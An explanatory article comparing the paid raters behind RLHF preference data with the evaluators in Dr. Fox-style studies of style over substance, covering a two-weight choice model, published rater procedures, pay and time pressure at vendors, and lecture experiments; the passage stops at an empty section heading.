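# How the raters behind RLHF differ from the evaluators in studies of style over substance

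## What preference raters do and what style-over-substance studies measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people judge to be good. People compare answers the model has written, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the language model toward answers with high predicted scores. Researchers call these people annotators, labelers or raters. Most are paid and work from written instructions, and they usually compare answers to the same prompt.

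Decades before such models existed, psychologists and education researchers were studying a related kind of judgment. They asked whether a student evaluating a lecture, or a marker grading an essay, responds to its substance or its style. Substance means the features the judgment ought to depend on, such as correctness, completeness and sound reasoning. Style means features that can change while substance stays the same, such as length, formatting, confidence, fluency and charm. In the best-known case, the "Dr. Fox" lecture, an actor gave a live audience an entertaining talk with almost no content and received good ratings.

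Such findings may not apply equally to raters. Both groups face polished words that may be wrong, but a student in a lecture hall and a contractor with a queue of answer pairs judge under different circumstances, which can change how much style matters. So it helps to look first at what each group does.

### One preference label, from prompt to trained model

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, answered "Jacob Zuma", the name of a former president. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater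 preferred GPT-4's answer.

InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is an example of how training uses raters' choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the model learned to imitate them. Second, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine model-written answers to the same prompt. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs (six for four answers, 36 for nine) and used them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Third, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model. In this last step, the reward model scored answers in place of the raters, based on whatever it had picked up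 from their choices.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer is equally likely to be chosen. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Economists call this formula the binary logit model of choice (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter.

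Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization adjusts the language model directly from the labels, but Liu and colleagues show that it is based on the same formula and needs the same kind of data. Developers also use preferences from AI systems, or pairs that a program builds by checking mathematical answers. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI labels in the latest models. Human preferences remain most useful where no automatic check exists, which is also where it is hardest to tell whether a rater chose well.

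A preference label does not show that the chosen answer is correct, since both answers may be wrong and one merely less so. Many interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The label also omits the rater's reason. In the South African example, the winning answer was correct, but it was also longer, more courteous and more careful in tone. A rater who cared only about getting the president right would have chosen it, and so would one who knew nothing about South Africa but preferred full sentences.

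*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating preference data as ground truth because raters judge under instructions and time pressure, and may reward confidence in a wrong answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) similarly describes the preference label as "a situated record of comparative judgment" and says it does not directly measure quality.

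### How a style-over-substance study works

Ratings don't record the reasons behind them, so researchers who study style over substance create the material to be rated themselves. They vary either delivery or content while holding the other fixed, and the stronger designs do both in one study. They then compare the ratings with an independent measure of quality.

*An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974) is a clear example of the design. The researchers wrote six lecture scripts on the biochemistry of memory and had the original Dr. Fox actor deliver them word for word on videotape. Two lectures covered 26 teaching points, two covered 14, and two covered four. The researchers replaced the points they removed with filler, such as unrelated stories, announcements of what was coming, and circular talk. At each level of content, the actor gave one lecture with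 enthusiasm, humor, and charisma (which the researchers called "seduction") and one without. The researchers used a table of random numbers to decide which students saw which tape. Each group saw one lecture, filled in an 18-item rating form, and took a 26-question multiple-choice test on the topic.

Students may rate a lively lecture higher because the speaker charmed them, or because a lively speaker held their attention better and so taught them more, in which case the higher rating is right. A test of what they learned can distinguish between these explanations. If lively delivery raises the ratings but not the test scores, the ratings reflect something other than learning. The original Dr. Fox lecture had no test, and Ware and Williams concede that nobody can know from it whether the audience had an illusion of having learned.

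A study that varies content as well as delivery may also find that ratings don't change when a lecture loses most of its content. This insensitivity to content is a different fault from liking charm too much, although either can lead evaluators to rate a poor lecture above a good one.

Ordinary RLHF has no such test attached to each label, but developers can readily check whether raters agree. Ouyang and colleagues report that their trained contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. High agreement shows that raters apply a similar standard, but raters would also agree if they all skimmed the answers and picked the longer one.

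### Two weights in one choice

The two faults are easier to keep apart with a small extension of the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose that an answer's pull on a rater comes partly from its substance and partly from its style:

logit P(A preferred to B) = q × (substance difference) + s × (style difference)

Both differences are A minus B. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(P/(1 − P)), and the sigmoid turns it back into a probability. The substance weight q and the style weight s measure how strongly a difference in substance or style moves the rater's choice.

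A similar formula is already in use. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang analyze votes from a public website where users compare two anonymous models. They add style terms, such as the difference in length, to a Bradley-Terry regression. The other terms represent each model's strength, which is not quite the same as a measured difference in substance between two particular answers. They caution that an unmeasured factor can affect both an answer's style and its quality. For example, worked-out reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

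Suppose answer A is one unit better than B in substance and one unit worse in style. For example, A is correct but curt, while B is well laid out but wrong in an important detail. For a rater with q = 1 and s = 0.5, the logit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the rater picks A 62% of the time. If the same rater has no time to check the detail, and this cuts q to 0.4 but leaves s unchanged, the logit is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the rater picks A only 47.5% of the time. A rater can therefore come to favor the worse answer without caring more about style.

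A rater with a stronger preference for style would have the same choice probabilities on this pair. With q back at 1 and s raised to 1.1, the logit is again −0.1. We need other pairs to distinguish the two cases, as these calculated percentages show.

| Rater | q | s | A wins if one unit better in substance, style equal | A wins if one unit worse in style, substance equal | A wins if better in substance and worse in style |
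|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 38% | 62% |
| Hasty | 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% | 38% | 47.5% |
| Fond of style | 1 | 1.1 | 73% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Noisy | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% | 45% | 55% |

The noisy rater in the bottom row represents a common way of modeling unreliable people. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a single reliability number, β, which multiplies the whole score difference. Lowering β shrinks both weights by the same factor, so choices move closer to 50/50, but if the better answer was favored, it stays favored. A single β therefore cannot describe the hasty rater, whose preference switches to the other answer. Haste changes the ratio of the weights, so one unit of style makes up for one and a quarter units of substance instead of half a unit.

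Collecting more labels does not fix this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain why for a related case, in which strain shifts raters' judgments, though they offer a hypothesis and have no rater data of their own. Random errors tend to cancel out, but a shift that many raters share does not, even if the raters never influence one another. In the example above, if half of the labels come from careful raters and half from hasty ones, A wins about 55% of the time. Another million labels from the same mix would make the 55% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 62%. A reward model fitted to these labels would score A about 0.2 points ahead, compared with 0.5 if all the labels came from careful raters, and later training can magnify such distortions.

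The formula is a simplification, and it doesn't specify how to measure a "unit" of substance. Comparing the size of q across studies means little unless they used the same scale. The formula also assumes that the two weights simply add up. Ware and Williams designed their experiment partly to find out whether content and delivery interact, for instance whether content counts for less when the speaker is charming. If they do interact, q depends on style. Not every effect of style is an error. Headings can make a long answer easier to use, and a person who asked for a kind reply has reason to care about tone. Style becomes a problem when developers want a label to track correctness and it tracks presentation instead.

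### Six rating conditions

In *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, Marsh and Ware found that the influence of delivery in their own lecture studies depended on whether students had an incentive to learn. Incentive was therefore a moderator, a condition that makes an effect larger or smaller. Six moderators matter most when comparing raters with the evaluators in older studies. All six are circumstances of the work rather than traits of the person doing it, though expertise is partly both.

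- Time is how long the judge has, or feels free to take. Checking a claim can take minutes, while anyone sees at a glance that an answer has neat headings. Haste should therefore hurt the substance weight first.
- Pay and stake cover what the judge earns for the work and what he or she personally gains or loses if the judgment is right or wrong. An investor who falls for a smooth pitch can lose money. A rater who prefers bad medical advice does not have to follow it.
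- Expertise is the ability to recognize substance in the subject at hand. Without it q stays near zero on a technical question, and extra time helps only if the judge can look things up. Raters have a further handicap here, since they often did not write the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors could misread what a user had wanted.
- Guidelines are the written rules for the judgment. They can tell a rater to ignore length or to check facts. They also settle what counts as substance in the first place: the InstructGPT contractors put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.
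- Response format is the form the answer takes: a score for one item, a choice between two, a ranking of nine, with or without the option of a tie. Much depends on whether the judge sees items side by side (joint evaluation) or each one alone (separate evaluation). A missing step in a proof is easier to notice when the other answer contains it.
- The thing judged decides which kinds of style are present at all. A lecturer has a voice, a face and gestures. A written AI answer has none of these, but it has length, bullet points and an assured tone, and these may often go along with real quality. A hurried rater who uses length as a clue will then be right fairly often, and badly wrong on the answers where the clue fails.

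A study of style over substance estimates the two weights, or something like them, under one combination of these conditions. If charm had a large effect on students who had nothing at stake and saw a single lecture, that would be weak evidence about its effect on the same students before an exam, and weaker evidence about people who compare two written answers. The effect could grow in the new setting, or it could shrink because the setting raises q or removes the kind of style that caused the effect.

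Raters differ from the evaluators in older studies in several ways at once, and these differences may have opposite effects. Time pressure may lower a rater's substance weight, while the side-by-side format may raise it. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, lists related questions as still open: whether labels made at work match what end users want, whether paid raters make the same choices as volunteers, and whether raters follow their instructions or their own values. The two-weight formula can express any of these differences, but we need evidence to determine the size and even the direction of each.

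## What papers, surveys and press reports record about raters' working conditions

There is no public census of raters. Developers describe their procedures in technical papers, most usefully in those from 2022 and 2023, but give little detail about pay or time limits. Workers describe pay and time limits to unions and journalists, but often don't know what a company did with their ratings. The two kinds of record seldom cover the same people. Both also come from interested parties, since developers want their data to look sound and unions and unhappy workers want better conditions.

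### Two rater pools from 2022

Ouyang and colleagues hired the contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They chose people largely for agreeing with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking model answers, and looked for roughly 75% agreement on each task. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts and listed the topics and groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive speech. None of these tests measured knowledge of a subject such as medicine or programming.

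Raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (for example, whether it gave harmful advice), and then ranked all the answers to the prompt. The format combined separate and joint evaluation, but the reward model was trained only on the rankings. Raters could declare ties and skip a prompt whose purpose was unclear. Ouyang and colleagues wrote instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. In their instructions for the final evaluations, they told raters that a helpful answer is not "overly long or rambling". The interface displayed the time a rater had spent, but they describe no time limit.

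They also sent the team an anonymous survey, which 19 people answered. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). About three quarters were under 35, about 90% had a bachelor's or master's degree, and none had a doctorate. All 19 found the instructions clear, and 17 thought the pay was fair. However, fewer than half of the raters replied, and those who did were giving their answers to the people who had hired them.

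For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic recruited US workers, mainly from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. They largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn, and continued the conversation with the one they preferred. For a separate dataset on harm, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response.

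The researchers reviewed the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, on the conjecture that people who write well also judge well. They did not remove anyone for disagreeing with them. With so few people producing so much of the data, one worker's preference for long answers could noticeably affect it.

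These workers had written the prompts themselves, so they knew what they wanted, whereas the InstructGPT raters often had to guess. They were less good at judging facts. Bai and colleagues told them that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest responses, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The researchers report that workers often preferred responses containing links that did not work. Such links make an answer look well sourced, though clicking on one is enough to find that it is broken.

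The pay scheme may be part of the explanation. MTurk pays by the task, so a worker who stops to check something earns less per hour. On Upwork, where hourly pay was easy to arrange, the researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations. But the MTurk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data.

The Anthropic workers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. InstructGPT's 73% measures agreement among raters, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Both are less impressive than they sound, because two people who pick between two answers at random agree half the time. As a rough guide, suppose that each person matches some common standard with probability p and errs independently. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 73% agreement implies that p is about 84%, and 63%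 implies about 75%.

Screening does not clearly explain the difference. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test, and these raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more often than the screened raters did.

### What developers have disclosed since

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined the public documents behind six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen. He checked each set of documents for answers to ten questions, such as how the developer chose and trained its raters, and graded how detailed the answers were. Only the documents for early releases of GPT, Claude and Llama gave detailed information.

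Llama 2, from 2023, is the last of these well-documented cases. Meta's raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta gave them separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Meta also described tests of grammar, reading comprehension and judgment of sample answers, but Chalkidis points out that these were for people who wrote example answers, so the preference raters may not have taken them.

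| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 contractors | US crowdworkers, with about 20 people supplying most of the data at first | Number undisclosed |
| Who wrote the prompts | Mostly OpenAI's customers | The raters | The raters |
| Task | Score each answer, then rank four to nine | Choose between two at each turn of a conversation | Choose between two and mark the strength of preference |
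| Basis of selection | Agreement with researchers and handling of sensitive text | Quality of the worker's own conversations | Unclear for preference raters |
| Amount of data | Rankings for about 33,000 training prompts | About 160,000 comparisons | About 1.4 million comparisons |

In 2024, Meta added a step for Llama 3 in which raters could edit the answer they had chosen. The edited answer ranked first, the original version second and the rejected answer last. Editing requires closer reading than choosing, so the step could make raters notice more of an answer's substance. Meta disclosed nothing new about who these raters were or how it selected them, and by then AI models were generating most of the data for this stage of training.

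Later documents give even less detail about raters. Alibaba listed six labeling criteria for Qwen 2.5, including truthfulness and conciseness, but did not describe the people who applied them. OpenAI has given no further information about its raters since InstructGPT. Anthropic stated for Claude 3, and in similar words for Claude 4 in May 2025, that it works with outside platforms that hire and manage data workers, whose tasks include selecting preferred outputs. Chalkidis found little more than this about raters in any of the 2025 documents.

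He suggests several reasons for the decline. Developers may be guarding trade secrets, and they may have little new to report about human feedback. They have also shifted their attention to reasoning and software tools, and increasingly use feedback from AI systems instead of people. The best-documented raters are therefore among the earliest. A researcher who wants to imitate RLHF raters in an experiment today can copy the procedures of 2022 in some detail but has to guess at the current ones.

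### Raters are not all answering the same question

The early papers also differ in what they want from a rater. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles.

In the first, which he calls extension, raters stand in for the designers and should answer as the designers would. Ouyang and colleagues write that they are aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Their selection of raters who agreed with them fits that aim.

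In the second role, raters provide evidence about something the designers don't know, either a fact about the world (whether a dosage is correct) or what a community thinks (whether people find a joke offensive). Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work in this category because the researchers hoped the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for light vetting.

The third role, authority, is rarer. Raters who represent the public get to settle a question because of who they are, whether or not they have special insight. Coyne's examples include "jury learning", a method for choosing which groups should determine a system's verdict, and in what proportions.

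A rater's role determines what counts as a mistake. If a rater is extending the designers' judgment and the designers wanted a neutral tone, choosing the friendlier of two answers is wrong. If raters have authority over tone, that choice can't be wrong. If the question was whether a dosage is correct, a choice based on friendliness is bad evidence of correctness. In the two-weight formula, tone can therefore belong to substance in one task and to style in another. Older studies contain a similar ambiguity, since a student who rates a lecture highly may be reporting enjoyment or estimating how much they learned.

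Developers often don't state what role raters should take. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne argues that raters could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, personal judgment or a community's standards. He thinks the confusion may help explain why raters often disagree, but he offers no measurements. He proposes separate raters and instructions for different qualities. For example, people with relevant knowledge would check a dosage, while the company could decide whether its model should sound excited or neutral.

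This makes agreement harder to use as a measure of quality. Low agreement is a problem if raters are supposed to copy the designers or report facts. But if they are supposed to represent a divided public, the developer should expect disagreement, and removing the dissenters would make the ratings less representative.

### Pay, time and training in a 2025 survey

The most detailed figures on pay and time come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. For this report, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them at greater length.

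The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Part-time employees had a median of $14.60, while full-time employees and independent contractors earned about $21. These figures leave out time spent waiting for tasks. Two thirds of respondents waited at their computers for at least three hours a week, 26% waited for more than eight, and only 30% received pay for that time. Someone with the median hours and wage who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns about $11.76 per hour at the computer.

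Some 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks, and more than half of those, or a little over a third of the whole sample, found it often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% had skipped or escalated tasks for lack of time at least once in a while, and 33% did so frequently every week. So raters who are short of time sometimes give no rating instead of a careless one, and the tasks that need the most checking may be the most likely to be dropped.

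Other employers enforce time limits through pay. A worker at Telus, one of the largest vendors in the survey, described being allowed five minutes to review a video that might run for three hours, and said that anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. At a rate of $14 an hour, a worker who took ten minutes would earn $7 an hour on that task. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, described tasks that expired without pay if a worker exceeded the maximum time. Under these rules, raters who go over the limit to check more carefully lose pay, even if they catch an error.

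Respondents also risked suspension if they fell short of the vendor's standards. Almost a third had been suspended, in most cases without pay, yet only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. Unlike an investor, a rater has reason to satisfy whatever check the vendor runs, so the effect on substance depends on the check. Comparing ratings with verified answers rewards accuracy, while comparing them with other people's ratings rewards guessing what others will choose. In the second case, raters may find it easy to coordinate on a visible feature such as length.

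The report's headline figure on training is that 87% of respondents were "regularly" assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. That figure counts everyone except the 13% who answered "never". About 46% had the problem several times a week or more, and another 37% had it at least once a month. That is still a lot of unprepared work, but the 87% groups workers who had the problem as rarely as once a month with those who had it several times a week.

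We can't use the survey's percentages to estimate what share of preference labels comes from hurried or undertrained raters. Union members tested the questionnaire before the organizers distributed it on social media and through worker networks, which people with grievances are more likely to follow. Some respondents rated chatbot answers, but others rated search results, wrote content or screened it for safety, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity do not give separate figures for people who compare AI answers. The accounts of particular pay rules and time limits are more useful, since they describe arrangements under which some people rate AI systems.

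The contented InstructGPT raters worked in a small group and could ask OpenAI's researchers questions. Many of the 2025 respondents worked for contractors and subcontractors, with several companies between them and the developer. Because of this difference, the contrast between the two groups does not necessarily mean that conditions got worse after 2022.

### Timers and consensus meetings at GlobalLogic

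The press reports are mostly about Google, especially raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. Varsha Bansal spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for the Guardian in September 2025. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom she quotes, reproduced her article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

According to her sources, GlobalLogic began in 2023 with 25 "super raters", a group that includes people with specialized knowledge. The team grew to almost 2,000 before layoffs in 2025 shrank the combined workforce of super raters and generalists to about 1,500. Generalists started at $16 an hour and super raters at $21. Many of the early recruits were teachers, and others had master's degrees in fine arts or doctorates in physics. The total number of people who do such work for Google is uncertain, but The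 Nation (2025) gives one person's estimate of as many as 12,000 across seven to ten contractors.

One rater told Bansal that about six months into the job, her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, and sometimes more. If a task contains two 500-word responses, reading them once at 250 words a minute takes four minutes. That leaves 26 minutes for checking under the old limit and 11 under the new one, a cut of about 58%. A shorter limit could therefore lower the substance weight without changing the style weight.

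Another worker, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, received less than a week of training. She recalled that her managers first told her to put quality before quantity, then complained when she spent an hour on one task, and later told her to "just get the numbers done". Rachael Sawyer, who has rated Google's products since March 2024, described dozens of tasks a day with ten minutes for each. These individual recollections cannot establish a typical time limit, but they are consistent with what workers from several vendors reported in the union survey.

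GlobalLogic also had several people rate the same case and meet to resolve any differences. One worker said that in practice the more domineering person "bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli told Bansal that such meetings can improve accuracy, but warned that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the outcome. If a developer calculates agreement after the meetings, it will look higher than agreement among people who judged alone. The remaining errors will also no longer be independent, although the rough calculation above assumes they are.

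In most lecture studies, students fill in forms separately and have no such meetings. The meetings could make ratings depend more on substance, since a rater who found a factual error can show it to the other, but they could equally favor a confident rater who found none. Workers' recollections can't establish which happens more often.

### Rating outside one's expertise

In late 2024 TechCrunch reported a change in the rules that GlobalLogic passed on to its Gemini raters. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes both versions. Previously, raters who lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" for a task were supposed to skip it. Under the new rule, they were not to skip prompts that needed specialized knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about what they lacked.

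A super rater told Bansal that he got several questions a day that he was not qualified to handle, including recent ones on astrophysics and mathematics. Jackson-Artis had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, though she had no expertise in the subject.

The parts of a technical answer that a layperson understands are likely to include its tone, organization and apparent thoroughness. Google's spokesperson told TechCrunch that this kind of feedback is valuable because raters consider "style, format, and other factors" as well as content. That is a fair point if the company wants to know whether readers find an explanation clear, since a non-expert can provide evidence about style. But the rating could mislead if someone later treats it as evidence that the answer is correct. The rater's note could prevent this only if it stays attached to the rating.

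In earlier guidelines for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, Google told some raters to judge from current knowledge or a quick web search and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* notes that one training example concerned dosages of a blood pressure drug. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater and union member quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, said that raters who didn't know something were to ask Gemini rather than do their own research. If Gemini repeats a mistake from the answer being rated, a rater who checks this way will confirm a false answer.

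Raters do catch some errors. One evaluator in the union survey reported recognizing a false claim in a response that recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. But a rater has to know the subject or have time to look it up, and these accounts describe raters who sometimes had neither.

Google told Bansal that the ratings are among many data points for measuring its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, these workers are evaluating finished or nearly finished products, not producing the preference labels that train a reward model. But one GlobalLogic worker described choosing between two responses to a prompt under written guidelines, which is what a preference rater does. Google also wrote in its paper on the first Gemini models, as quoted by Chalkidis, that it collected preferences from human raters and used them to train reward models.

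Both accounts can be true. Google may get its training preferences from other people, or "directly" may mean only that a rating has to pass through a reward model or an engineer's decision before it changes anything. Outsiders can't tell which. So the reports are good evidence about how some people rate AI answers, but weaker evidence about the labels used to train any particular model.

### Doctors and lawyers instead of crowdworkers

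Part of the market has since moved toward credentialed professionals. By 2026, firms such as Mercor, which recruits workers for AI developers, were hiring doctors, lawyers and others at far higher pay than GlobalLogic's raters received. Much of this work is writing rubrics, or lists of criteria for grading an answer.

Writing a rubric is a different task from choosing between two answers. A doctor might specify that a good reply must state the maximum safe dose and warn about kidney disease, and another person or an AI system then checks each answer against that list. Because the doctor decides what matters before seeing a polished answer, the polish is less likely to influence the decision. But the rubric won't cover errors its author didn't anticipate, and whoever applies it still has to recognize whether an answer meets each criterion. The fact that more professionals are being recruited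 therefore doesn't show that the people who make ordinary pairwise choices have become more expert.

A credential does not guarantee that an employer will use a worker's expertise. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had sought experts in particular areas of biology but later gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer who did not know the subject marked down the worker's response, and the worker had to appeal. In that case, quality control could have made the final judgment worse.

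Higher pay for some raters has not ended time pressure on others. Developers can hire specialists for some tasks while vendors rush the generalists who do the rest. The rater whose timer fell to 15 minutes joined GlobalLogic in early 2024 and worked on successive versions of Gemini while the company was already employing people with doctorates.

### Which raters fit the usual picture

Many RLHF raters differ from the crowdworker that writers on the subject often imagine, who is short of time, lacks expertise and has nothing at stake. The word "crowdworker" suits Anthropic's MTurk workers of 2022, but it is misleading for InstructGPT's team, which had screening, detailed instructions and regular contact with researchers. It also fits many vendor staff poorly, since 81% of respondents to the union survey were part-time or full-time employees. Staff at GlobalLogic had supervisors and meetings,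 and their colleagues could argue with them about a rating.

The evidence of time pressure is strongest for vendor staff in 2024 and 2025. The 2022 papers describe no timers, but MTurk workers were paid by the task, which gave them a reason to hurry. The sources here contain little information about whether specialists who write rubrics work under time pressure.

Expertise depends on the match between a person and a prompt. A physicist is a layperson on bladder cancer, and an MTurk worker who asks about a familiar hobby may judge the reply well. Letting raters skip unfamiliar prompts, or write their own, can improve the match without hiring anyone new. Google's 2024 rule made a good match less likely. Finding out whether experts judge AI answers better requires experiments with such answers.

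Raters can lose wages or work over a slow or unusual rating, so the claim that they have nothing at stake is only partly right. Students who evaluate a lecture don't risk suspension for an unusual verdict. Raters do not have to live with the answers they approve, and in most of these records no one learns later whether an answer harmed a user. Where raters face such penalties, they have more reason to be quick and conventional than to be right.

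The usual picture of raters comes closest to being entirely true of a generalist at a vendor who must rate a technical answer before the timer runs out, and is least accurate for a well-paid specialist who writes grading criteria in their own field. Published records do not show how many of today's preference labels come from either kind of rater.

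## Laboratory experiments with lectures and texts

A generalist rating an AI answer about astrophysics has something in common with Dr. Fox's first listeners, who were educated but knew little about the lecture's subject and lost nothing by praising it. Over the following decades, researchers varied what the lecturer said, what listeners could gain by paying attention, and what the questionnaire asked. Other experiments used written work, which is closer to what a language model produces.

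### An empty lecture and a friendly questionnaire

In 1970, a group of American university teachers heard a talk called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Their hosts introduced the speaker, an actor, as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behavior. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, who published the experiment in 1973, had based the talk on a popular article on game theory and added invented terms, faulty inferences and contradictions. Strømsø (2016), in *Forførende entusiasme* ("Seductive Enthusiasm"), a Norwegian review of the research that followed, explains that this group saw Fox in person, while two later groups watched a film of the talk.

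The three groups had 11, 11 and 33 members, according to *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an online discussion of the original paper. They included psychiatrists, psychologists, social-work educators and school administrators. The live talk lasted an hour, and Fox then took questions for half an hour. Nobody realized that the content was nonsense. The statistics magazine *Significance*, describing the talk to psychiatrists and psychologists, reports that everyone said Fox had stimulated their thinking and 90% said his material was well organized.

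Without a control group, it is hard to tell how good these ratings were. No audience heard the same actor give a sensible lecture, or heard the nonsense in a dull voice, so perhaps these people would have rated any conference speaker as highly. The questionnaire also made praise easy. Most of the questions needed a yes or no, and "yes" was the favorable answer on five of the seven listed in the forum discussion. Someone who tends to answer "yes" on questionnaires would therefore have given Fox a good rating. Kurtz (2014) reports in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* that nine people even said they had read his publications.

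Many of the favorable answers were also true. The researchers asked whether Fox seemed interested in his subject and presented it in an interesting way, and he did. They did not ask whether listeners had understood him, and some of the written comments suggest that they hadn't. One person found the talk "too intellectual", and another felt that Fox had left out the last few phrases that would have tied his ideas together. These listeners apparently noticed that something was missing and blamed the level of the talk or a small lapse by the speaker.

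Naftulin and his colleagues showed that a room of professionals can approve of a talk without noticing that it makes no sense. They also concluded that satisfied students may have only an illusion of having learned, but they couldn't show this without a test of learning.

### When the actor left content out

Ware and Williams made the missing comparisons with six filmed lectures. The 207 students came from general-studies classes at Southern Illinois University and had a median age of about 20. Nobody introduced the lecturer as an expert. The average results were as follows.

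| Delivery | Teaching points covered | Satisfaction rating | Correct answers out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Expressive | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Expressive | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the actor was expressive, cutting 22 of the 26 teaching points lowered the rating by only 4.1 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The same cut lowered it by 14.3 points when he was flat. In these ratings, substance therefore had much less weight when the speaker was expressive, an interaction that the simple two-weight formula leaves out.

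Expressive delivery added 9.3 points when the lecture was full of content, but 23.6 and 19.5 points when much of the content was gone. If something similar happens with AI answers, style will influence raters most when the answers are weak.

Students who saw an expressive lecture also got more test answers right, which suggests that charm did more than fool them. Delivery accounted for more of the variation in test scores than content did. The expressive lecture that covered four points and the flat one that covered 26 produced the same average test score, 9.5. Students rated these two lectures about equally. Those ratings seem badly wrong if they should measure how much a lecture covers, but reasonable if they should measure how much students learned from it.

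The ratings did not match learning in other comparisons either. When expressive lectures covered less content, the test score fell by three points but the rating hardly changed. When flat lectures covered less, the rating fell sharply but the test score fell by only 1.1 points. Ware and Williams describe the ratings of flat lectures as more valid because they tracked content coverage, but those ratings did not clearly track learning any better. The researchers also concede that an enthusiastic lecturer may have made students try harder on the test instead of teaching them more.

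These averages can be roughly translated into preference labels by assuming that the ratings follow a bell curve with the spread that Ware and Williams report. A randomly chosen student who saw the expressive lecture with four points would then have about a 60% chance of giving a higher rating than one who saw the flat lecture with 26. But these students each saw only one lecture, and someone who watched both might notice how much the expressive one left out.

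Expressive delivery may not always help beginners learn. *Instructors’ expressive nonverbal behavior hinders learning when learners’ prior knowledge is low* reports that it hindered them. Any gain in learning from a lively speaker is therefore less certain than the gain in ratings.

### A reason to pay attention

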